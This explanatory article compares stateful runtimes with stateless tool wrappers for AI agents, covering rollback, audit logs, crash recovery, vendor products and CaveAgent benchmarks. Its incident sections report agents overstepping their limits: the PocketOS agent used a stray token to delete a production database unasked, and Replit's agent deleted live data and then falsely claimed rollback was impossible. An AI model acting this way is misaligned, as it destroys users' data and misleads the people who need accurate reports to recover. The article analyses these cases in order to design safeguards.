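# Stateful runtimes and stateless tool wrappers for AI agents: rollback, auditing, recovery and security

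## What it means for an agent's tools to keep state

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. To pursue a user's goal, it can read and edit files, run commands, query databases and call web services. The model produces only text, so all of its actions pass through the surrounding software, whose developers must decide how much should carry over from one action to the next. The software can be a thin layer that passes on each request and retains nothing, or a fuller execution environment that keeps a history of the work, saved copies of the files, running programs and the agent's permissions. This choice affects how easily people can reverse an agent's mistake, reconstruct what it did or restart it after a crash, and what an intruder could steal or corrupt. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from the companies and researchers who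 built the systems.

### How text becomes action

An agent's basic mechanism is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt, and the model responds with either a final message or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, a command or a remote service. For instance, a call to Codex's shell tool contains the tool's name, the command, the directory to run it in and an identifier. The *harness*, the program that calls the model in a loop and routes its tool calls, runs the command. It then appends the output to the prompt as text, under the same identifier, and sends the longer prompt to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model produces a final message.

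Codex keeps the conversation history in its harness and resends it on every round. OpenAI's interface has a parameter that would let the server hold the earlier turns, but Codex doesn't use it, primarily "to keep requests fully stateless" and to serve customers who have opted for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, though caching on the server avoids much of the repeated computation. When the prompt nears the limit of what the model can process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.

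The terms "stateless" and "stateful" fit single layers better than whole agents. A *stateless wrapper* is a layer that passes each tool call to a program or service and keeps nothing afterwards. A *stateful runtime* is an execution layer that keeps information between the agent's calls, such as a log, saved copies of files, live processes or permissions. Builders choose between stateless and stateful designs separately in five places.

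| Place | What it may hold | How to return it to an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The request, past tool calls, their results | Cut the later turns from the prompt |
| The harness | The plan, task status, logs, permissions | Reload a saved copy |
| The tool server | Open connections, logins, half-finished operations | Whatever the server's builder provides |
| The sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent's code and commands run) | Files, installed packages, running processes | Restore a snapshot taken beforehand |
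| Outside services | Production databases, deployed code, payments, sent email | The provider's own undo, if there is one; otherwise a new action that offsets the old |

An agent system can combine stateful and stateless parts in almost any way. Codex keeps the conversation in its harness, not on the model's server, and edits real files on the user's machine. Its sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes a service that gives each user session (one user's run of work with an agent) its own small virtual machine for up to eight hours. Files and installed packages can survive a stop and a restart, but the machine and its working memory disappear when the session ends. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models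 to tools, has removed its protocol sessions, but a tool server that follows it can still keep data between calls.

An agent that changes anything is never completely stateless. If a wrapper runs a delete command and keeps no record of it, the disk has still changed, but the agent's own software does not track that state.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, divide state more coarsely into three kinds: the agent's own, that of the program coordinating several agents, and external state. For each, they ask who can observe it, whether anyone can revert it, and whether anyone can reproduce it after a failure. A harness can save the model's context, but nobody can regenerate it from the inputs, because it consists largely of earlier model output and the model may produce something else next time. In their example, an agent crashes after reasoning through several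 possible edits but before writing any. The code repository is unharmed, but a restarted agent has to repeat the reasoning.

Restoring state in one of the five places does not restore it in the other four. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or a request already sent. The paper's list of what a complete *rollback* (a return to an earlier saved state) must cover includes files, processes, aborted turns in the session history (which the harness could otherwise reload later), uncommitted writes to the agent's long-term memory, and cached computation on the server that runs the model.

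### One task and one crash

Suppose a company asks an agent to add a delivery-notes field to its customer records. The agent has to alter a table in the production database, deploy new code that uses the extra column, and email the customer who wanted the feature. The harness crashes after the second step, before the agent sends the email.

In the first design, stateless wrappers stand in front of the database, the deployment platform and the mail service, and the harness keeps the conversation only in its working memory. After the restart, only the original request remains. The column exists and the new code is live, but no record on the agent's side connects either to this task. When the model is prompted again, it may well start over at step one. *ClawVM* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory in the harness, describes a similar hypothetical case in which an assistant forty turns into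 a morning routine loses its state in a reset, queries calendars it has already inspected and restarts from step 1 of a plan it had completed through step 5.

A capable model can avoid this outcome by inspecting the table first, or by inferring from a "column already exists" error that the change has already been made. Mraz and colleagues count inspection as a recovery method that gives agents an advantage over ordinary database transactions. But it works only if the outside service has something to inspect. If the crash had come one step later, the agent would need a searchable outbox to find out whether the customer had already received the email.

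The wrappers have no undo function. An engineer can restore a database backup or an earlier release if the database and the deployment platform kept them. An auditor would find timestamped entries under the agent's credentials in both services' logs. The user's request, the model's output and the order of the agent's steps would be missing unless somebody saved them elsewhere.

In the second design, which has a stateful runtime, the harness writes to an *event log*, an append-only record of model calls, tool calls and results, in storage that survives the crash. Anthropic has built a product around such a log. Before each step, the harness also saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the state that execution can return to. After the crash, a new harness process reads the log, finds two completed steps and continues with the email. The auditor gets the request, each call and each result in order.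 How far the auditor can trust that record depends on who could write to it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an architecture in which the harness keeps its control and audit logs outside the stores that the agent reads and writes.

The stateful runtime can undo less than its record might suggest. Restoring the checkpoint returns the sandbox to its earlier condition, including the source files and the script that altered the table. The altered table and the live deployment stay as they are because they are *external effects*, changes outside the runtime's control. If the agent had been working on a test database inside the sandbox, restoring the checkpoint would have reversed the change to the table too. For external effects the runtime needs *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one it cannot undo. For example, the only way to compensate for a sent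 email is to send another. In this case, the agent can redeploy the previous version and drop the column, but dropping the column deletes any notes that staff have entered in the meantime.

The log can also omit a deployment that took place. This happens if the harness crashes a moment earlier, after the platform has accepted the new code but before the harness has recorded the result. If the harness instead records the step before deploying, a crash in between leaves the log showing a completed deployment that never happened. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders. It built equivalent versions of each workflow, injected a failure between the action and the record, and resumed from the latest checkpoint with the framework's own recovery mechanism. Acting first failed in 90 cases and recording first failed in 93, so the order made almost no difference.

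The harness needs the server's help to close this gap. It can attach an *idempotency key* to a request, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat and not perform it twice. The harness stores the key before sending the request. After the crash, it sends the same request with the same key, and a server that has already done the work returns the earlier result. This works well where providers support it, but many actions lack that support. The harness also has to reuse the stored key rather than let the model compose a new request.

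### The output commit problem

Computer scientists encountered this limit long before language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples: a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer. A system can restore its own state but cannot recall what it has already sent out. Before it sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails afterwards. This is the *output commit problem*. In the deployment example, the runtime must save everything that led up to the request in durable storage before sending it. Otherwise, the runtime could restart from a point at which it has no record of deciding to deploy.

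Input needs similar care because the outside world may be unable to repeat a message. A common approach is to save each message before the program processes it. For an agent, this means saving tool results before the model receives them, since a second query to a live database may return something else.

Log-based recovery, as Elnozahy and colleagues describe it, also assumes that a program runs as a series of deterministic stretches, each beginning with a nondeterministic event such as an arriving message. If the system logs every such event and replays them in order, the program returns to the state it had before the crash. This assumption fits language models badly because a model's response is itself nondeterministic. *Safe to Resume?* notes that sampling can produce different outputs from the same checkpoint. A runtime can log each response and reuse it during recovery instead of calling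 the model again. After the last logged response, however, the runtime has to call the model again, and the new response may lead to a different decision about an action that has already taken effect.

*ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit restored agents, classes checkpoints' inability to undo external effects as an instance of this old problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several newer designs from 2026 that record released effects or hold effects back for checking, and finds that each makes explicit what recovery covers but none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached an external service. For any product with a rollback button, it is useful to find out, in the paper's words, "what a snapshot contains and which effects escaped it".

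### OpenAI, Amazon and the word "stateful"

The best-known commercial argument for keeping state is OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (27 February 2026). Bedrock is Amazon's platform for building and running AI applications. Most developers reach a model through a stateless API, which treats each request as independent. According to OpenAI, this suits prototypes with one prompt, one answer and perhaps one tool call, but production work runs over many steps and needs approvals and the results of earlier actions. With a stateless API, OpenAI says, each development team has to work out how to store state, invoke tools, handle errors and resume long tasks safely. The new runtime would carry forward a "working context" of memory and history, tool and workflow state, use of the environment, and the limits of the agent's identity and permissions.

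This announcement was for a product not yet on sale and contained no measurements. The complaint is fair within limits, because in the crash example somebody has to write the log, the checkpoints and the code that resumes the task, and few teams will want to do that. But the announcement promised resumption and governance and did not mention undoing an effect. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found a similar imbalance in research, with more effort going into accumulating and retrieving state than into governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

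The word "stateful" also had a contractual meaning. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, held the exclusive right to host OpenAI's stateless APIs on its Azure cloud. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft reaffirmed that right and added that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that a runtime environment fell outside the right. The distinction mattered financially because Amazon was investing $15 billion in OpenAI, with another $35 billion to follow under certain conditions. The technical difference was small, since a stateful runtime still has to query a model and, as Codex shows, can do so entirely through stateless requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* relays press reports that Microsoft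 executives thought the planned product might breach the agreement and that the company considered legal action.

The dispute lasted two months. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud, so the distinction between stateless and stateful no longer mattered under the contract. The next day Amazon (2026) opened a limited preview of Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, which The Decoder identifies as the runtime promised in February. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI* lists its parts as OpenAI's models, the Codex harness, and AgentCore, where the agent's code runs by default. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, and Amazon says that it logs every action. The product has still not reached general release, and on 1 December OpenAI (2026) described it as available in public preview.

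OpenAI has meanwhile released stateful tools of its own. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), published in April, presents a generally available developer kit that separates the harness from the sandbox. If the sandbox fails, the kit can restore the agent's state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. The separation also helps keep credentials away from model-written code. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a hosted service that entered public beta in September. OpenAI runs the Codex harness, and the developer chooses where the sandbox runs. OpenAI also keeps the session, which its *Agents API* documentation defines as a durable instance of an agent. Because the service retains that state, customers cannot use it with zero data retention, even if they supply the sandbox themselves. In January, Codex was still sending the whole conversation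 with every request to accommodate customers who use zero data retention.

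## PocketOS and Replit: deleted databases and the question of undo

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Railway, the cloud provider hosting the database, recovered the data about three days later. Nine months earlier, an agent on the app-building service Replit also deleted a live database, then told its user that a rollback was impossible, although the rollback worked. Both users got their data back from copies held by the providers, and both providers have since changed what an agent can delete or how long a deletion stays reversible.

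### How the agent reached the volume

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. The company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a disk at Railway that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises its holder to send commands to a provider, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not realised that it could also delete volumes.

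The agent then used curl, a command-line program for web requests, to send a single request directly to Railway with the token, the name of an operation (`volumeDelete`) and the volume's identifier. Railway's server deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and its backups were deleted too because, according to Crane, Railway stored them on the same volume. All this took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

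Railway agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab prints the same request and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token had the widest permissions that Railway issues. Crane's account is the source for the credential mismatch.

Crane's post, written on Saturday 25 April, places the deletion on "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before it, so the deletion happened on 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. Some later texts, such as *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), date it to 25 April instead.

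That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from emails, calendars and the payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor. PocketOS had meanwhile restored its three-month-old backup, so its database no longer matched Stripe's current records. Customers who had signed up after the backup was made were missing from the database, but Stripe was still billing them.

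### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer as a written confession, presenting it as the agent "on the record". According to this answer, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, did not check whether the environments shared the volume, and violated every principle it was given.

The agent's confession is poor evidence of why it acted. The model generated the text afterwards, in reply to a question about the disaster, and a model can produce a fluent admission whether or not it describes what led to the call. A log could confirm or refute some of its statements about actions, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but no log could confirm the guess about staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* gives a similar warning about details that come from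 the chatbot. The confession also quotes two rules, and only the first, an order never to guess, fits the case. The second forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and doesn't cover a cloud provider's storage.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but nothing outside the model enforced them, and the agent deleted the database anyway. Crane's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that the provider's interface and tokens should enforce such rules, with confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message.

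### How the data came back

Several reports describe a lasting loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data. Both are consistent with the situation on the first weekend, when Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

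Later evidence, however, suggests that the data was recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. If so, a usable copy had existed all weekend, and PocketOS was waiting for someone with access to it.

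Abdelwahab explains that Railway customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also stores "disaster backups" for every customer at another site in case a data centre fails. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and any records that depend on it, and this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. The article does not specify which copy Railway used.

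Customers could not count on such a rescue. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer writing as antjanlaban (2026) used the same `volumeDelete` operation to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. This was apparently a person's mistake, with no agent involved. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked Railway for any snapshot. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did carry that warning in mid-April.

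### Delayed deletion at the provider

Railway had already built an undo for deleted volumes, but only for people who used its dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident, describes the mechanism. Railway first checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the account has one. A background process then marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the process clears the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. Railway runs this process on Temporal, a system that records each completed step, so the countdown can survive a crash of Railway's servers.

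The published code also has a shortcut that deletes the volume at once if a request is missing an instruction to delay, a user, or an identifier for the change. Automated deployment scripts relied on direct requests taking effect immediately, and the code handled the agent's request the same way.

After the incident, Railway gave direct requests the same 48 hours for undoing a deletion, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. This protection works whether the agent uses a stateless wrapper, a stateful runtime or a bare curl command, because the provider keeps the state needed for the undo. Railway emails the restoration link to the workspace's administrators, as a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains, so an agent with only an API token would not receive it.

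Delaying a volume's deletion can block new deployments. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer on Railway's free plan could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted against the storage limit.

It also protects the disk only as a whole. In May, the customer docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that they had lost bookings, customer details and financial records to a database command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same. They were told that Railway has safeguards against the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact, and the company could not reverse a query inside the database unless the customer had set up backups. On 15 May, Railway listed point-in-time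 recovery for Postgres, the database software involved, among its updates. This returns a database to a chosen moment, so it can reverse such a command.

Crane's complaint about where backups are stored is still partly valid. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups" and that customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment. Railway's offsite copies reduce the danger, but a company that wants a copy it controls must store one where the credentials on its developers' machines give no access.

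### What would have stopped the request

Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's sandbox would not have brought back PocketOS's volume, because the deletion happened outside the sandbox. The token would still have been in its file, and if the checkpoint included the conversation, the restored agent would have had no record of the deletion.

A log would not have restored the data either. Crane could publish the exact command, including the volume's identifier, so a record of the call evidently survived. Such a record helps a customer tell the provider quickly what was deleted, and a fuller one could have shown when the agent opened the file with the token. But the useful safeguards would have blocked the request before it reached Railway or made Railway refuse it.

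A narrower token is the obvious safeguard, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether one was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Railway's *Public API* lists three types, which give access to a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. A token for the staging environment could not have authenticated a request to delete a production volume.

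However, this token was for managing domains. If those were the domains of the live service, the narrowest suitable token would have been one for the production environment. To let a token change domains but not delete disks, Railway would have to limit tokens by operation, which none of the three types does. In August 2026 a user called dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, asked for a read-only token to give to an agent and learned that Railway had none. The reply suggested telling the agent to ask permission before destructive actions, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS. Narrow tokens can also block legitimate work. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, another user reports that some routine changes fail with an environment token and need one for the whole workspace.

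Keeping the token where the agent could not read it would have prevented the deletion, whatever the token's permissions. Railway now steers agents towards a browser login. According to its guide for agents, the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, at viewer, member or administrator level, and the access tokens that applications receive through this login expire after an hour. Railway's own tool server for agents leaves no token on the disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes from this that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That goes too far, because the PocketOS agent had a command line and called Railway directly, and an agent in the same position could still ignore the tool server and use an old token from a forgotten file.

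A filter on outgoing requests could also have caught the call, although the design of Railway's interface makes this harder. All operations go to one web address, and the body of the request determines whether it reads a name or deletes a volume. A filter that checks only addresses must therefore allow or block them all. Blocking them all would have been fine if the staging task didn't need Railway. Otherwise the filter would have had to read each request and recognise dangerous operations, or hold requests until a person approved them.

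### Replit: a working rollback that the agent denied

The Replit incident of July 2025 had a much simpler cause. Replit lets people build and host applications by describing them to an agent, and Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business software companies, had been using it for nine days. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the customer's account. The agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. It didn't need a stray token, because the app had a single database for both development and live use, and the agent had direct access to it.

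The agent then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that there was no way to roll back. This was false, and SaaStr writes that it nearly prevented the recovery. SaaStr calls the statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have generated a confident answer without the relevant information. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on the agent that caused the damage to judge whether the damage is reversible.

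The means of recovery existed before the incident, and Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases at the time, had described how it worked. Neon kept a history of all changes to a database, typically for up to seven days. When a user previewed an earlier checkpoint, Replit asked Neon for a *branch*, a new version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint's timestamp. A branch shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so Neon did not have to copy all the data to make one. The agent could delete the tables without deleting the history, because the history was stored outside the database it was working on.

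Replit changed its platform within weeks. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced measures within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that new apps would have separate development and production databases, and that developers would have to move changes into production themselves. Replit gave the agent access to its documentation on 1 August (Replit, 2025), and later added a way to restore a deleted database, according to its *October 31, 2025* changelog.

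Replit's current rules are stricter. *Production databases* states that the agent cannot modify the production database. It can read live data only through a *read replica*, a read-only copy that follows the original with a short delay. The separation relies partly on credentials, since the variable containing the database's address has one value in the agent's sessions and another in the published app. If a user deletes a whole production database, Replit keeps it for seven days and its support staff can recover it. These are Replit's own claims, and the restriction covers the production database that Replit manages. A user who stores the login for an outside database among the app's secrets may give the agent another route to live data.

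The agent's work can still delete production data indirectly. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production to test them on, and waits for approval. According to the documentation, if a user renames a column and does not confirm the renaming when asked, Replit drops the column's data. Preventing an unwanted deletion now depends on the user understanding these prompts.

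Replit's rollback button also restores less by default than users might expect from its description. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as a complete snapshot of the project, including its files, packages, settings, conversation and database contents. But a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, so if an agent damages the development data, the rollback restores the old code without repairing the data. The user has to tick a box to include the development database, and restore production separately by choosing a point in time. Excluding production by default makes sense because rewinding a live database also erases the orders and accounts that customers have added since, even when the agent's mistake had nothing to do with them.

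### Later deletions

Similar reports have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), relays a case from July 2026 that rests on one Reddit user's word. The user had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma makes this comparison using a "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not include them. The agent reported the damage itself, and the user could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

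Several of the protections that would have helped PocketOS would not have worked in this case. The agent didn't need a stolen token because the user had given it access. Delaying the volume's deletion would not have helped because the volume survived. A filter for words like "delete" or "drop" would have missed a command whose name suggests a comparison. A read-only database login or a separate development database would have stopped it.

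In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, apparently on one developer's word. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are Windows folders that link to other folders. Unlike PocketOS's volume, files on a local disk can be restored from a checkpoint on the agent's side, provided that the checkpoint includes the linked folders.

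## CaveAgent: giving the agent a persistent Python session

In the PocketOS and Replit incidents, agents damaged external databases. An agent also produces its own state as it works, such as a filtered table or a computed total. Codex returns these results to the model as text. CaveAgent, a research framework published in January 2026, instead keeps them as variables in a live Python session, and the model acts by writing code that runs there.

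The session works much like a Jupyter notebook, in which a programmer runs cells of code one at a time and each cell can use variables from earlier ones. Before a task starts, the developer places functions and data in the session. The model's prompt lists their names, types and short descriptions but not their contents, so the model has to print a value to see it. At the end, the developer's program can take the finished objects from the session without parsing the model's text.

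### The two update rules

CaveAgent keeps two records of a task, the text that the model reads and the state of the Python session. At step $t$ the model reads the text history $H_{t-1}$ and writes a response $R_t$ containing a block of code $c_t$. Both records then change:

$$(o_t,\ S_t) = \mathrm{Run}(S_{t-1},\ c_t)$$

$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(R_t,\ \mathrm{Shape}(o_t,\ L_{\max}))\}$$

In the first rule, $S_t$ is everything in the session after step $t$: variables, functions and imported libraries. $\mathrm{Run}$ executes the code in the state left by the previous step and produces the new state and an output $o_t$, which is whatever the code printed or the error it raised. The second rule adds the response and the output to the history. If the output is longer than the limit $L_{\max}$, $\mathrm{Shape}$ replaces it with a request for the model to print a summary.

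The second rule does not include $S_t$, so a table of any size can stay in the session without lengthening the prompt. The model receives only what its code prints about the table.

### Filtering a table of 100,000 rows

Suppose a shop has a table of 100,000 orders and a user wants those from 2026 that went to Germany and cost more than €500. The numbers here are illustrative and assume 20 tokens per row (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). In the text-only version, one tool fetches the orders from 2026 and another filters the rows the model passes to it.

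| Step | Rows left | Every result as text | Table kept as a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from 2026 | 12,000 | 240,000 tokens returned, then 240,000 copied into the next call | About 40 tokens: a line of code and a row count |
| Sent to Germany | 900 | 18,000 returned, then 18,000 copied | About 40 |
| Over €500 | 40 | 800 returned | About 40, plus 800 to print the rows |
| Total | | 516,800 | About 920 |

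In the text-only version, the model has to reproduce 12,000 rows exactly to make its second call, and it may drop a row or change a digit. In the session, Python passes the rows to the second call, so the model never writes them out. The model can still get a filter condition wrong. If some rows record the country as "DE" and others as "Germany", a filter for one misses the other, and a model that sees only row counts may not notice.

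There is some evidence that models damage data they rewrite. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models carry out chains of edits and their reversals on real documents. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Those edits restructured the documents, so plain copying should go better. Tools for handling files and running code did not help, partly because the models mostly still rewrote files themselves. Much of the text that tools return is also unnecessary. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens.

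The text-only version is a deliberately bad design, since a single database query could apply all three conditions. There are also simpler ways to keep data out of the prompt. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) still uses ordinary tool calls but stores large outputs elsewhere and gives the model short pointers to them.

### What the developers measured

CaveAgent's developers used two public benchmarks to compare it with ordinary function calling, in which every result goes back to the model as text. Tau²-bench simulates customer service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model makes the right calls in response to a single request. The table gives average success rates over three runs, in per cent, with function calling first and CaveAgent second.

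| Model | Tau², airline | Tau², retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3 → 60.0 | 77.2 → 81.9 | 86.9 → 94.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 38.0 → 40.7 | 41.2 → 54.7 | 89.8 → 94.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.0 → 55.3 | 60.8 → 71.3 | 89.2 → 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 → 56.7 | 72.5 → 76.6 | 94.4 → 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.7 → 56.0 | 65.8 → 69.6 | 89.6 → 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 → 68.0 | 70.8 → 76.3 | 94.3 → 94.3 |

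CaveAgent scored higher than the baseline in 11 of the 12 Tau² comparisons, but on the airline tasks only the gains for DeepSeek and Gemini clearly exceed the variation between runs. The retail gains are more certain, except for Claude's, which is uncertain because one baseline run was unusually good. On BFCL, the three closed models did not improve.

These comparisons also change two things at once, because CaveAgent lets the model write programs as well as keep variables between steps. The developers examined 24 retail tasks that Kimi K2 solved with CaveAgent and failed with function calling. The model's CaveAgent code used loops in 92% of them and conditionals in 83%. In one task, a customer wanted to return the order sent to Texas. The baseline tended to check one or two orders, while CaveAgent looped through them all, which doesn't require variables to persist between steps. CaveAgent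 solved 83 tasks overall and function calling solved 71, which implies that function calling also solved 12 tasks that CaveAgent failed.

CaveAgent's developers wrote their own tests of persistence and did not include a stateless baseline. In these tests, four models changed variables over several turns while a checker inspected the session. Across 40 turns involving home automation and bank accounts, success rates ranged from 81.3% for Qwen3-Coder to 100% for DeepSeek.

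They also measured token use on tasks in home devices, finance and online shopping, with one run per model. CaveAgent used 28% fewer tokens than function calling with DeepSeek, 21% fewer with Gemini and 3% fewer with Qwen3-Coder, and it succeeded more often with all three. A third agent kept its state in files and worked through a command line. With Gemini, it matched CaveAgent's 96% success rate but used about 50% more tokens. In the finance tasks, its conversation history was shorter than CaveAgent's, but the harness added the extra tokens by repeating instructions on saving and loading files in every prompt.

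CaveAgent's largest gains came on 30 tasks using stock-market data. The developers also tested an intermediate version that kept the persistent session but could not pass objects in and out of it.

| Task | CaveAgent | Session without object passing | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data queries | 100%, 123,000 tokens | 80%, 250,000 | 80%, 295,000 |
| Analysis | 100%, 116,000 | 100%, 119,000 | 10%, 1.34 million |
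| Charts | 90%, 405,000 | 40%, 1 million | 30%, 663,000 |

Passing objects directly helped with queries and charts but made almost no difference to analysis. None of these versions runs code in a session that clears its variables after each step. The developers leave that comparison to future work.

### What persistence adds by itself

Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *I-PTC* while testing their own similar system at Berkeley. They gave GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the same tasks with a persistent session and with a fresh one for each program. Persistence raised the average success rate in all eight pairs of configurations, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, although several gains were within the variation between runs.

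Persistence alone did not save tokens. In the simplest configuration, GPT-5.4 mini used 129,000 tokens with persistence and 72,000 without, probably because it took more steps and each step sent the history again. Most of the full system's savings came from letting the model look up tool descriptions when it needed them, which doesn't require a persistent session. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example in which loading only the necessary descriptions cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

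The models used the stored state. When Mao and colleagues reran each of GPT-5.4's cells in an empty session, 61% failed because something from an earlier cell was missing. Persistence reduced calls to the underlying services most clearly in follow-up questions. For the second question in a conversation, the full persistent system made 4 to 8 calls, compared with 27 to 31 without persistence. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with the full system than with stateless programs (82.9% against 84.2% for Opus, and 80.6% against 83.9% for Sonnet).

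Persistent sessions are now available commercially, since Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists them as a feature of its newer versions.

### Stale, overwritten and hidden variables

A variable holds a copy of the data from when the code created it. If a customer cancels one of the German orders after the agent has loaded the table, the order stays in the agent's copy until the agent reloads the table. Variables can also become inconsistent with each other. If the agent removes duplicate orders from the main table, the filtered table it made earlier still contains them, and Python gives no warning.

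Keeping the same information as text has a similar problem. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both answered all 40 correctly from a snapshot of the final state. If the code updates a variable at every step, the model can print it to get such a snapshot. This is a good reason to use a session to store values that change, as long as every change is made through the session.

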